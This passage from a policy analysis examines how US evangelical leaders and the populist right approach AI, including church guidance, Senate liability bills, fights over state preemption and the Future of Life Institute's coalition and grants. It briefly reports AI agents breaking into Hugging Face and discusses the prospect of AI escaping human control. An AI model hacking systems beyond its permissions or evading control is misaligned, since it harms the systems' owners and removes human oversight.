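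It is a guide for ministers who use AI. Its seven principles again rest on the belief that God created everyone in his image. A minister should tell his church how he uses AI, check what it produces and never pass off its work as his own. He should be very careful about giving it personal information about his congregation. Missionaries may use it, but it must not take their place, and it should never replace counseling or personal mentoring. The drafters worry that people will blur the line between humans and machines. They don't discuss superintelligence, and they ask nothing of governments or AI companies. They write that nobody will create anything that surprises God, because he is in control of all things.

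The delegates to that month's annual meeting in Orlando did not take up the subject either. None of the 11 resolutions in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) is about AI. They cover subjects such as immigration, antisemitism, political violence and assisted suicide. The closest, on church in a digital age, approves of digital tools as aids to ministry but rules out online baptism. The delegates adopted 11 resolutions, according to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026).

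| Document | Addressed to | Position on AI that people cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Statement of Principles, 2019 | Churches and the public | AI will far surpass many human abilities, but Christians need not fear it |
| Southern Baptist resolution, 2023 | Church members, industry and government | No innovation can usurp God's power |
| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | The president | The country should not develop it |
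| Rome statement, October 2025 | Companies, governments and believers | Nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public |
| Weapons letter, April 2026 | Congress | People must keep control of lethal force |
| Brentwood Statement, June 2026 | Ministers | None |

Southern Baptist documents became more practical over these seven years, while warnings about loss of control came from coalitions of individual evangelical leaders. Some of the difference may be because outside organizations hosted or organized the strongest warnings. Some of it is also due to the audience, since a minister who wants to know whether he may use a chatbot to outline a sermon has little use for a paragraph on superintelligence. The Brentwood Statement therefore doesn't show that its drafters think the danger is imaginary. But a Southern Baptist who learns about AI only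 from his denomination's recent guidance may not learn that other evangelical leaders fear losing control of it.

### End times, evangelism and bias

Some pastors have expressed more alarm about AI than appears in any of these documents. Joseph Hutchinson, 74, leads a Baptist church of about 150 people in Orangeburg, South Carolina. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal that October, reported that he opened a recent sermon with the Book of Revelation and explained how AI would fit into the end times. "AI wants to be God," he told the congregation. He preached on it because people kept asking him about AI, and he said it made them more anxious than anything else he had seen in about 50 years of preaching, including wars and the economy.

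Many evangelicals read Revelation as a forecast of real events. In its thirteenth chapter, a tyrant called the beast rules the world, an image of him speaks, and nobody may buy or sell without his mark. A preacher could easily connect the speaking image with AI and the mark with digital payments.

Sermons like Hutchinson's could make people take loss of control seriously even if they never hear from a computer scientist. They could also persuade people that laws are useless, because no law can stop what has been prophesied. Hutchinson told Higgins that when others predict doom, people conclude that "the preacher must have been right". A listener who thinks this way may see each new AI disaster more as a reason to go to church than to call a senator. The 2023 resolution draws a calmer lesson from the same belief in a final judgment. It quotes the Southern Baptists' statement of faith, which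 says that God will end the world in his own time and his own way, and so implies that no machine can end it.

Higgins still thinks AI companies have reason to worry about pastors. One person he quotes says that pastors are starting to speak out because people are frightened, and that churches are good at helping people campaign for what they want. Nobody seems to have counted how many pastors preach about AI and the end times, so Hutchinson may not be typical.

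News about AI also reaches evangelicals directly. In *AI takeover*, published in September 2026, the British newspaper Evangelicals Now asked whether AI could end humanity. The article was prompted by an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, and by a swarm of AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

Other evangelicals see AI mainly as a way to spread the gospel. At the Missional AI Summit in London in July 2026, speakers described new opportunities for evangelism and urged Christians to shape the technology before people with "very different values" did, according to Laryea's *AI Is an evangelistic opportunity but Christians must shape its future*. Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* reports that Steele Billings, the president of Gloo AI, likewise told Christians that they must get involved rather than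 just watch.

The ERLC and Kim also want Christians to shape AI, but people can do that by writing laws or by building products. A ministry that relies on AI to reach people has a reason to want better models soon. The signers of the letter to Trump tried to keep such ministries on their side by mentioning that they themselves used the latest technology to reach "countless millions".

Many evangelicals also fear that AI will be biased against them. The ERLC's researchers warn pastors that developers may have trained AI systems to favor interpretations of the Bible that Baptists reject. Tyler Deaton, whose foundation sponsored the Rome summit, called AI "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom", as Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) reported.

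This fear brings religious conservatives into the debate, but it doesn't automatically lead them to support safety rules. Someone who thinks a chatbot is slanted against Christians may want a law requiring fair treatment of religion, but may also oppose giving a federal agency power over AI models in case its officials make the slant worse. This person would more easily accept a test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, than a test of a model's values.

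AI companies have tried to reassure believers by consulting them, but this has also created suspicion. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had talked to scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about its chatbot, Claude. Robert Maginnis responded in The Patriot Post's *Who Will Write the Theology of the AI Age?* (2026), a column that first ran in The Washington Stand, the news site of the Christian lobby Family Research Council. He wondered whether chatbots would convey what Christians believe or what technology companies think they should believe. He wrote that "Listening is one thing", but that the company alone decides what goes into the product.

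Maginnis is open to the conversation, and had just returned encouraged from a conference on AI in Rome. His complaint is about power, and he has a point, because a company can ignore any advice it gets. This puts clergy in an awkward position when AI companies ask for their advice. If they refuse, they have no influence on systems that millions of believers use, but if they accept, other Christians may suspect that the company is using their reputation. Critics of the evangelical climate campaign similarly made an issue of its funding from a liberal foundation.

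### What churchgoers told pollsters

In a 2026 Lifeway Research survey, 61% of American Protestant churchgoers said they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28% said they were not, and 11% weren't sure. The Brentwood Statement quotes the survey without giving its sample size.

About a third of practicing Christians had used AI in the past month for spiritual guidance or to answer questions about the Bible, according to Maginnis's summary of a Barna Group report dated November 16, 2026. 48% said they would trust it with their spiritual growth. When asked how AI should talk about faith, 26% wanted it to sound like a warm pastor and 18% like an understanding friend.

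The two surveys covered different groups, but if both figures held for the same people, at least 9% (61 + 48 − 100) would be concerned about AI's influence on Christianity and still trust AI with their own spiritual growth. The overlap is probably larger. These people would be a natural audience for the Brentwood Statement, which warns ministers against letting a machine do a pastor's work.

Neither result is much evidence of how evangelicals view the dangers in the letter to Trump or the Rome statement. Someone who worries that AI will weaken their church may never have thought about whether anyone could switch AI off. Many Protestant churchgoers also aren't evangelical, and about half of evangelicals don't attend church every week. A pollster would have to ask evangelicals directly whether they share their leaders' fear of losing control of AI, and then whether they would support a law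 to prevent that even if President Trump opposed the law.

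## What the populist right says against the AI companies

Around three dozen church leaders signed a letter to President Trump in May 2026 asking the government to test and approve potentially dangerous AI systems, as WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported. Steve Bannon and other Trump allies also signed, bringing the total to more than 60, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The signers told Trump that America should lead the world in AI, but not by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public.

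Humans First, which calls itself a conservative social movement, organized the letter. Its chairwoman, Amy Kremer, was a leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, and helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6 riot at the Capitol. She planned rallies against data centers in five states for July 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report.

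Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, divides conservatives into three camps on AI and calls these critics the Skeptics. They come mostly from the religious and populist right, but he also includes two more conventional Republicans, Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. On Bannon's program *War Room* in January 2026, a White House reporter described a different split among the president's advisers and lobbyists, in which populists worried about jobs, security hawks worried about China and pro-family groups worried about children were united against investors who wanted AI to develop faster (Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

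### The National Conservatism conference

Speakers made many of the populist arguments at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, an annual meeting for conservatives who put nation, family and religion ahead of free markets. About 1,200 people registered, including many Trump administration staff. Senator Josh Hawley spoke about unemployment, and others spoke about censorship and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

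Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, said in his talk that superintelligence could exterminate humanity. But he had noticed that many people found this too speculative or distant to worry about, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if everyone survived and the AI companies got the future they wanted.

Miller argued that superintelligence would take every job, including new ones, because it could learn them faster than people could. The companies would then earn all the income and pay taxes to support everyone else. He asked how long they would keep paying, and said families would fall apart once husbands and wives no longer depended on each other for a living. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the values of Silicon Valley, AI companions would make human partners seem disappointing, and people would treat the machine as a god.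 He proposed strict laws and treaties to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

Some conservatives feared that China would build it first. He replied that neither country could win such a race, because the machine would take power from whichever government built it. Once both governments understood this, he argued, neither would want to cheat on a ban. That holds only if both believe they would lose control, since a government that trusted its own engineers would still be tempted to cheat.

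Later that day Miller took a microphone and told Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism. Both men were invited speakers. That month, WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* called the rift between the tech right and social conservatives a "gaping chasm".

### Jobs, children and censorship

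Job loss is one of the populists' main arguments, but they offer few remedies. Nicastro finds their proposals especially vague on labor, because the subject raises uncomfortable questions for Republicans. Paying people who lose their jobs would expand the welfare state, which is part of what Miller fears. In November 2025 Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. The bill would help Congress track job losses but would not prevent them.

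The family groups have clearer demands. They blame chatbots for encouraging children to kill themselves, and they object to AI tools that produce fake pornography of real people. In October 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed banning AI companions for minors. The Institute for Family Studies wants companies to be liable for harm to children. The reporter on *War Room* expected the whole country to sympathize, since parents have already watched social media hurt their children.

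Hawley went after social media companies for allegedly censoring conservatives before he took on AI, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. Other conservatives fear that AI will censor them on a larger scale, because a chatbot that answers millions of questions can favor one side without deleting anything. Rasley, in *Don’t Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, says he would be much less skeptical of the rush to build AI if a model took its highest values from the Bible, the Constitution and other founding texts. He objects to the builders' values, so a company that moved just as fast but had different values could satisfy him.

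### Transhumanism, power and loss of control

Bannon says the leaders of AI companies are building AI partly for money and power and partly because they hope to live forever. On an episode of *War Room* that Salon quoted, he called them the most irresponsible people who could be building it and compared them to the four horsemen of the apocalypse. Joe Allen, a writer on transhumanism who appears on the program, told Salon that Bannon doesn't mean the horsemen literally. But Allen thinks Bannon is much more literal when he calls transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit.

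This argument may persuade religious listeners who would never read a technical paper, and it has some basis in what people in the industry have said. Bannon told Blaze Media that "we are summoning the demon", a phrase Elon Musk used about AI in 2014. Chronicles' *MAGA’s Transhumanist Tension* describes Marc Andreessen's meme mocking Pope Leo as showing contempt for moral concerns.

The complaint about power is more political. Bannon told Blaze Media that the basic question was whether the "tech bros" or the American people would run the country. Kremer said of the AI companies, "All they care about is power and control and money." Local opponents of data centers complain about harm to their own towns. In *Are AI and its Massive Data Centers the Answer*, DeWeese and Meder describe residents who see huge buildings change their communities and lower the value of their homes.

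Bannon wants the government to test powerful systems and approve them before release. At an event where Senator Bernie Sanders also spoke, he said he would prefer Trump to order this himself because he expects legislation to be enormously complicated and slow (Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). In October 2026, Humans First published a broader "America First AI Policy" whose proposals include export controls and visa restrictions (Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Export controls suit a conservative audience because people can support them out of distrust of China as well as of the companies.

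**Hawley's bills.** Hawley has the most detailed plan for preventing loss of control. On September 30, 2026, he led a Senate hearing on AI agents that hack into computer systems, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). He argued that AI is a product, so a company that makes it recklessly should pay when the AI crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

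The bill Hawley introduced with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, covers both developers and the people who operate AI agents, and includes criminal as well as civil penalties for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable for reckless design and operators for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, wanted strict liability for developers, under which a victim doesn't have to prove fault. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to show under Hawley's standard that the company had ignored a serious risk, but under strict liability only that the company's agent caused the damage. Ohm also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human criminals in mind.

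Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works best for harms they could afford to pay for. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits will not make it fully account for a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. Another bill, from Hawley and Blumenthal, would act earlier by having the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control and use by foreign enemies, as well as serious damage to civil liberties, competition and jobs. In a September letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), the two senators wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and asked congressional leaders for a vote.

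### The tech right's case

According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the tech right believes that AI will create abundance and that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and it wants a single federal law in place of state rules. It argues that regulation protects established companies because complying with a rule may cost a start-up nearly as much as a large company, which can more easily afford it.

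Much of the Republican Party sides with its tech-right members on China. Rick Scott of Florida told Hawley's hearing that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America must stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the country had to keep innovating so as not to fall behind. Both senators could argue this without denying that AI was dangerous, because an American who fears dangerous systems may want America to have better ones if China will build them anyway.

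The case against state rules is strongest where the rules conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, pointed out at a December 2026 panel that some states require companies to check users' ages, while some laws limit the personal information they can use to do it (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States may also define AI products differently. He said small businesses would suffer most and that some services might leave states with difficult rules. The Consumer Choice Center complains that state lawmakers have introduced thousands of AI bills, though most bills never become law.

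Congress could give companies a single set of rules by adopting the strictest state's standard nationwide, so consistency doesn't require weak rules. Schruers himself said that preemption wasn't an objective for its own sake. The deeper disagreement is over how strict the national rule should be and what happens while Congress fails to pass one.

Vice President Vance has tried to hold the two camps together. In *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, Farrell describes a speech in which Vance repeatedly told technology investors that their interests didn't conflict with those of populists. Farrell took the repeated denials as a sign that the conflict was serious. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* later declared the alliance dead, with the technology industry's priorities clearly dominant.

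### What the president has wanted

Trump has mostly sided with the tech right. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommended withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules, but also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

Trump's administration moved some way toward the critics in spring 2026. Google, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for security reviews, shortly before Humans First asked for mandatory reviews. According to Compact, the administration had also intervened to stop the distribution of new models it considered a threat to national security. Trump then signed the order on model access, which the bishops' lobbyist saw as a turning point. These steps show that Trump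 was willing to control AI for national security, but not that the populists persuaded him to.

In September a researcher quit Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the company's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. In the post that called the danger a hoax, he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that could bankrupt them, and promised that AI would be the greatest engine of economic development in history. When the companies signed safety commitments at the White House on September 29, Trump called them "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce a moral obligation. At Hawley's hearing the next day, the Democrat Andy Kim said Congress had to make sure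 such promises were not "empty declarations".

Republican leaders in Congress stayed close to the president's position. Speaker Mike Johnson preferred voluntary standards, while John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that at least "light touch" regulation would eventually be necessary.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption is the best test of the populists' strength, because they have opposed the president on it for more than a year. House Republicans made the first attempt in spring 2025 by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's main budget bill. Senators changed it so that states regulating AI would lose federal broadband money.

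Hawley and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee opposed the moratorium in the Senate. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the budget bill that contained it and came out against the moratorium only afterward. She told Salon that it "is not what President Trump ran on", which gave his supporters a way to oppose it without feeling disloyal to him.

Blackburn briefly accepted a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety, then changed her mind and offered an amendment to remove it altogether. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

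That margin exaggerates how many senators agreed with the populists. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting for it, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it, voted to remove it. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected, and governors have their own reasons to defend state power. With all 47 senators on the Democratic side opposed, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. The populists therefore needed only a few allies in their own party, and they had the advantage of defending existing law. In the evangelical dispute over climate change, the opponents of new laws had that advantage.

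That autumn, House leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, but they dropped the idea in early December. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. The Markup expected the order to hit California hardest because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state (*State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025).

An executive order can't repeal state AI laws, but it can put legal and financial pressure on the states that have them. Trump's order directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President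 or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

Colorado had replaced its AI law with a weaker version by then. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, and the governor signed the replacement in May, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but the administration got much of what it wanted.

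Utah was a harder test for the populists because Republicans run the state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed making AI companies publish their safety plans, report dangerous incidents and protect employees who speak out. The White House called his bill unfixable, and he withdrew it in 2026, though he plans to bring it back. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

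In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the main bill in Congress, a national framework that would preempt some state laws for three years (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

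Those exceptions matter to the populist coalition because a preemption law that left children's protections alone might divide the groups that defeated the moratorium. Family groups could keep the state laws they care about most, while people who fear losing control of AI would lose the chance to pass new state rules on disclosure and audits. Most of Fiefia's bill seems to fall in the forbidden areas. The America First Policy Institute's *An America First Federal AI Framework*, which supports Trump's order, similarly separates child safety and transparency from what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Fear of left-wing bias could also help a preemption law pass, since conservatives may want Washington to stop Democratic states from deciding what chatbots should say.

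In November Trahan published a plan to have the bill preempt only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. If the federal law required companies to report incidents within 30 days, a state could still require a report within 10, but the federal deadline would override a state's 60-day one. Without this limit, it could override the 10-day deadline too. It isn't clear who would decide which of two complicated laws was more protective.

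As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules, and Democrats were about to take over the House. Fiefia was still arguing against the bill's original terms on December 1, telling the panel with Schruers that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle children's safety, fraud and deepfakes. Populists and their allies had twice stopped Congress from overriding state rules by statute in 2025, but they had not passed a federal law of their own. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress while Trump remained opposed to regulation.

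### Hawley's word against Trump's

Republican voters now hear conflicting messages about AI from Trump and from Hawley or Bannon. All three are in-group messengers, but Trump leads the party, and his endorsement had more influence on his supporters in the POLITICO experiment.

The averaging model helps show what Hawley can achieve in that position. Suppose he raises the father's support for a safety-testing law from 35 to about 43, as the pastor did in the earlier example. If Trump then tells the father that the danger is a hoax, and the father gives that thought a value of 10 and a weight of 2, his support falls to about 36, close to where it started. If he had heard only from Trump, it would have fallen to about 29. A dissenting Republican may do more to keep opinion from dividing by party than to raise support, and an ordinary poll would record that effect as no change.

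It also matters what people come to worry about. Companies could satisfy several of the populists' complaints and still build a superintelligence.

| Complaint | How a company could answer it while building superintelligence |
|---|---|
| AI takes jobs | Share its profits with people who lose their work |
| Chatbots harm children | Keep minors off its chatbots |
| AI censors conservatives | Train a model on texts conservatives trust |
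| The builders want to replace God | Appoint religious leaders to its board |
| A few companies have too much power | Accept control by an elected president |
| AI may escape human control | It could not, unless it found a reliable way to keep control |

Miller would reject several of these answers because he thinks the first five problems get worse as AI becomes more capable. The populists can also reply that a law can pass even if its supporters have different reasons for backing it. A parent who cares only about chatbots can support Hawley's liability bill, which would also cover a runaway agent. This argument works for laws that address many harms at once, but less well for a narrow rule on testing superintelligence, which a parent might trade away for stronger protections for children.

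Some conservatives dislike both camps. An essay in The American Conservative argued that neither opposing technology nor accelerating it is a serious policy, and City Journal criticized both accelerationists and conservatives who want government to promote virtue. Other Republicans have tried to portray the critics as outsiders. In July 2026 Fox News reported that Humans First had recruited Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests (Schmad (2026), in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*). The conservative site Townhall repeated the charge the same day (Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*).

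This is source derogation, like the attacks on evangelical climate advocates over their liberal funding. The charge has some basis, because Humans First began as a cross-party group. At a meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026, Joe Allen appeared with an organizer from the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later, Humans First announced that it was an organization of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. DeWeese and Meder reply that opposition to data centers comes from local residents, not from radicals or China. That is a good answer for a neighborhood protest, but it doesn't show how conservative a national organization is.

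The histories that appeal to Trump's supporters count against Kremer and Hawley with other audiences. Trump's supporters may trust Kremer more because she helped organize the January 6 rally, while a moderate who was appalled by the riot may not want to share a cause with her. Hawley's vote that day against certifying the 2020 election damaged his work with Democrats on technology for years.

Harsh language may cause a similar problem. Miller told the conference that conservatives should treat the developers of superintelligence as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He believes the country needs to stigmatize their work before it can stop it, and he was pleased with the questions and interviews that followed. But some of the strongest evidence that AI might escape control comes from researchers inside the companies. An audience that regards them as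 traitors has little reason to believe them when they report a danger. A moderate who knows and likes someone in the industry may also stop listening to critics who use such language.

Trump has used the same distrust. He asked his followers to be suspicious because AI executives were calling for regulation. His allies blame concern about AI on effective altruism, a movement popular in Silicon Valley that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Someone who has learned from *War Room* that AI executives lie for money and power could easily conclude that they are lying about AI's dangers.

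Nobody has tested how such language affects moderates' views of AI, and not all populists use it. Hawley called AI safety researchers to testify at his September hearing, including the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test AI systems for dangerous behavior. He attacked the companies by comparing them to other makers of defective products. The other Republicans on the panel mostly kept talking about China, but several Democrats praised him.

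## Who brings these speakers together and who pays

Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim have signed two statements on AI alongside people their audiences usually oppose. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disasters, organized both. It also hosted the event where Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders appeared, and it pays religious and conservative groups to work on AI.

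An in-group messenger persuades people only while they believe the message is the messenger's own. A churchgoer who learns that a technology nonprofit paid for a course on AI may wonder whether the pastor would have chosen the subject without that money.

### The statement on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signers would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The Jewish and Christian leaders who met in Rome that month set nearly the same two conditions, and Moore and Kim signed both texts.

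Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the best-known signatories for FLI. They include Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama. Within days, Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, reported more than 29,000 signatures, and the total later passed 71,000.

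According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, its purpose was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence, meaning that everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. Republicans who were privately worried could see Bannon's name on the list and conclude that they could say so without leaving their own side.

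Because the statement was a single sentence, people could also sign it for different reasons. The AI scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and completely unnecessary. If a company proved its system safe, that would resolve Russell's objection but might not resolve Moore's.

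Moore also repeated, almost word for word, the sentence in his May 2025 letter to President Trump that contrasts useful AI tools with uncontrollable machines. The Future of Life Institute had already drawn the same contrast in *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a call for grant proposals that closed to new applicants three months before the letter. Allies often borrow each other's language, so the similarity doesn't show who wrote the letter, but anyone arguing that evangelical leaders were repeating someone else's message could cite it.

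FLI released a poll with the statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted proof of safety and control first. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone except the 5% who favored unregulated development. Only 73% supported strong regulation, so his figure probably includes people with no firm view. Transformer disclosed that FLI gives money to its publisher, so the coalition's organizer also partly funds some of the reporting on it.

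### The New Orleans meeting

In January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to agree on a longer text. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), Tegmark had invited them, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives. FLI had tested the idea at an earlier meeting in Manhattan.

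FLI deliberately invited no one from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs one of its programs, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to take over such meetings because of their size and money. FLI had taken a different approach with its 2017 conference, which produced principles for AI research that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed.

The group released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4. Its 33 principles include the October prohibition, with the same two conditions, and a requirement that people be able to quickly shut down powerful systems. Other principles would deny AI legal personhood, make companies test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, and create criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The signers also want to stop AI from replacing family, friendship and faith communities. Both conservative parents and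 AI safety researchers could find long-held goals among these principles.

The Future of Life Institute wrote the preamble, according to its meeting document, *Keep The Future Human* (2026). According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), coalition members worked on the text in several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but couldn't attend. Every principle had the support of at least 94% of those present. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but Tegmark chose the guests and left out the people with the most reason to object.

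By late 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed the declaration. Signers on the right included Bannon, Beck and the Institute for Family Studies, and those on the left included the Progressive Democrats of America and the former presidential candidate Ralph Nader. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also signed, although the industry was not represented at the meeting.

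The unions' support came with reservations. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor body, endorsed "the spirit of the Principles" but added a statement asking for stronger labor rights and more collective bargaining, which the 33 principles do not mention. Nguyen also had to correct her article because FLI had listed the AFL-CIO, a separate organization, as a signer, a serious mistake for a document whose main strength is its list of names.

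### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

Several hundred people attended the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that the program included religious leaders from several denominations and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The program also included Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026).

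Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". He asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing".

Bannon spoke after him and began with China. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" every part of the AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating companies at home. He then agreed with Sanders about the power of technology companies, saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

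A treaty needs China's cooperation, while Bannon wanted to deny China American chips and technology. The United States could in principle do both by using access to chips as a bargaining tool. But although the two men shared a fear and an opponent, they weren't offering a joint plan.

### Grants to religious and conservative groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes many of its grants. Its *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) and *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) give the sums it recommended for a conservative think tank and for a Latter-day Saint project on AI. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges* sets the limits for a larger program, for which FLI has chosen 16 projects. The University of Notre Dame has also announced awards to organizations studying the ethical and spiritual effects of AI (Heinzekehr, *Faith and AI rapid response grants*).

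| Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 |
| FLI | Faith Matters Foundation | $174,000 |
| FLI | 16 religious projects in several countries | $30,000 to $300,000 each, up to $1.5 million in total |
| FLI | Unions, parents, religious groups and others | Up to $5 million in total |
| FLI | Its own "Protect What's Human" advertisements | Up to $8 million |
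| University of Notre Dame | 12 organizations | More than $800,000 |

FLI's 2025 grants included the one to the Institute for Family Studies. The following year Michael Toscano, who runs the think tank's technology program, co-wrote its survey showing public support for holding AI companies liable for harms to children. He also endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration, which calls for such liability. Opponents could easily cite the grant to dismiss the survey, though the funding doesn't make its findings wrong.

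If FLI spent the full $1.5 million on religious projects, the average grant was about $94,000. Only a few of the 16 grants were for American conservatives. The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website, will discuss AI on a podcast, at its women's conference and in training for ministry leaders. A project at Wheaton College, an evangelical school in Illinois, will teach pastors about the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI. Another project will run small-group sessions in evangelical churches. New Polity, a Catholic media organization, will hold an event in Washington to celebrate Pope Leo's encyclical. Other recipients include Muslim scholars, Reform rabbis and a Hindu initiative in India.

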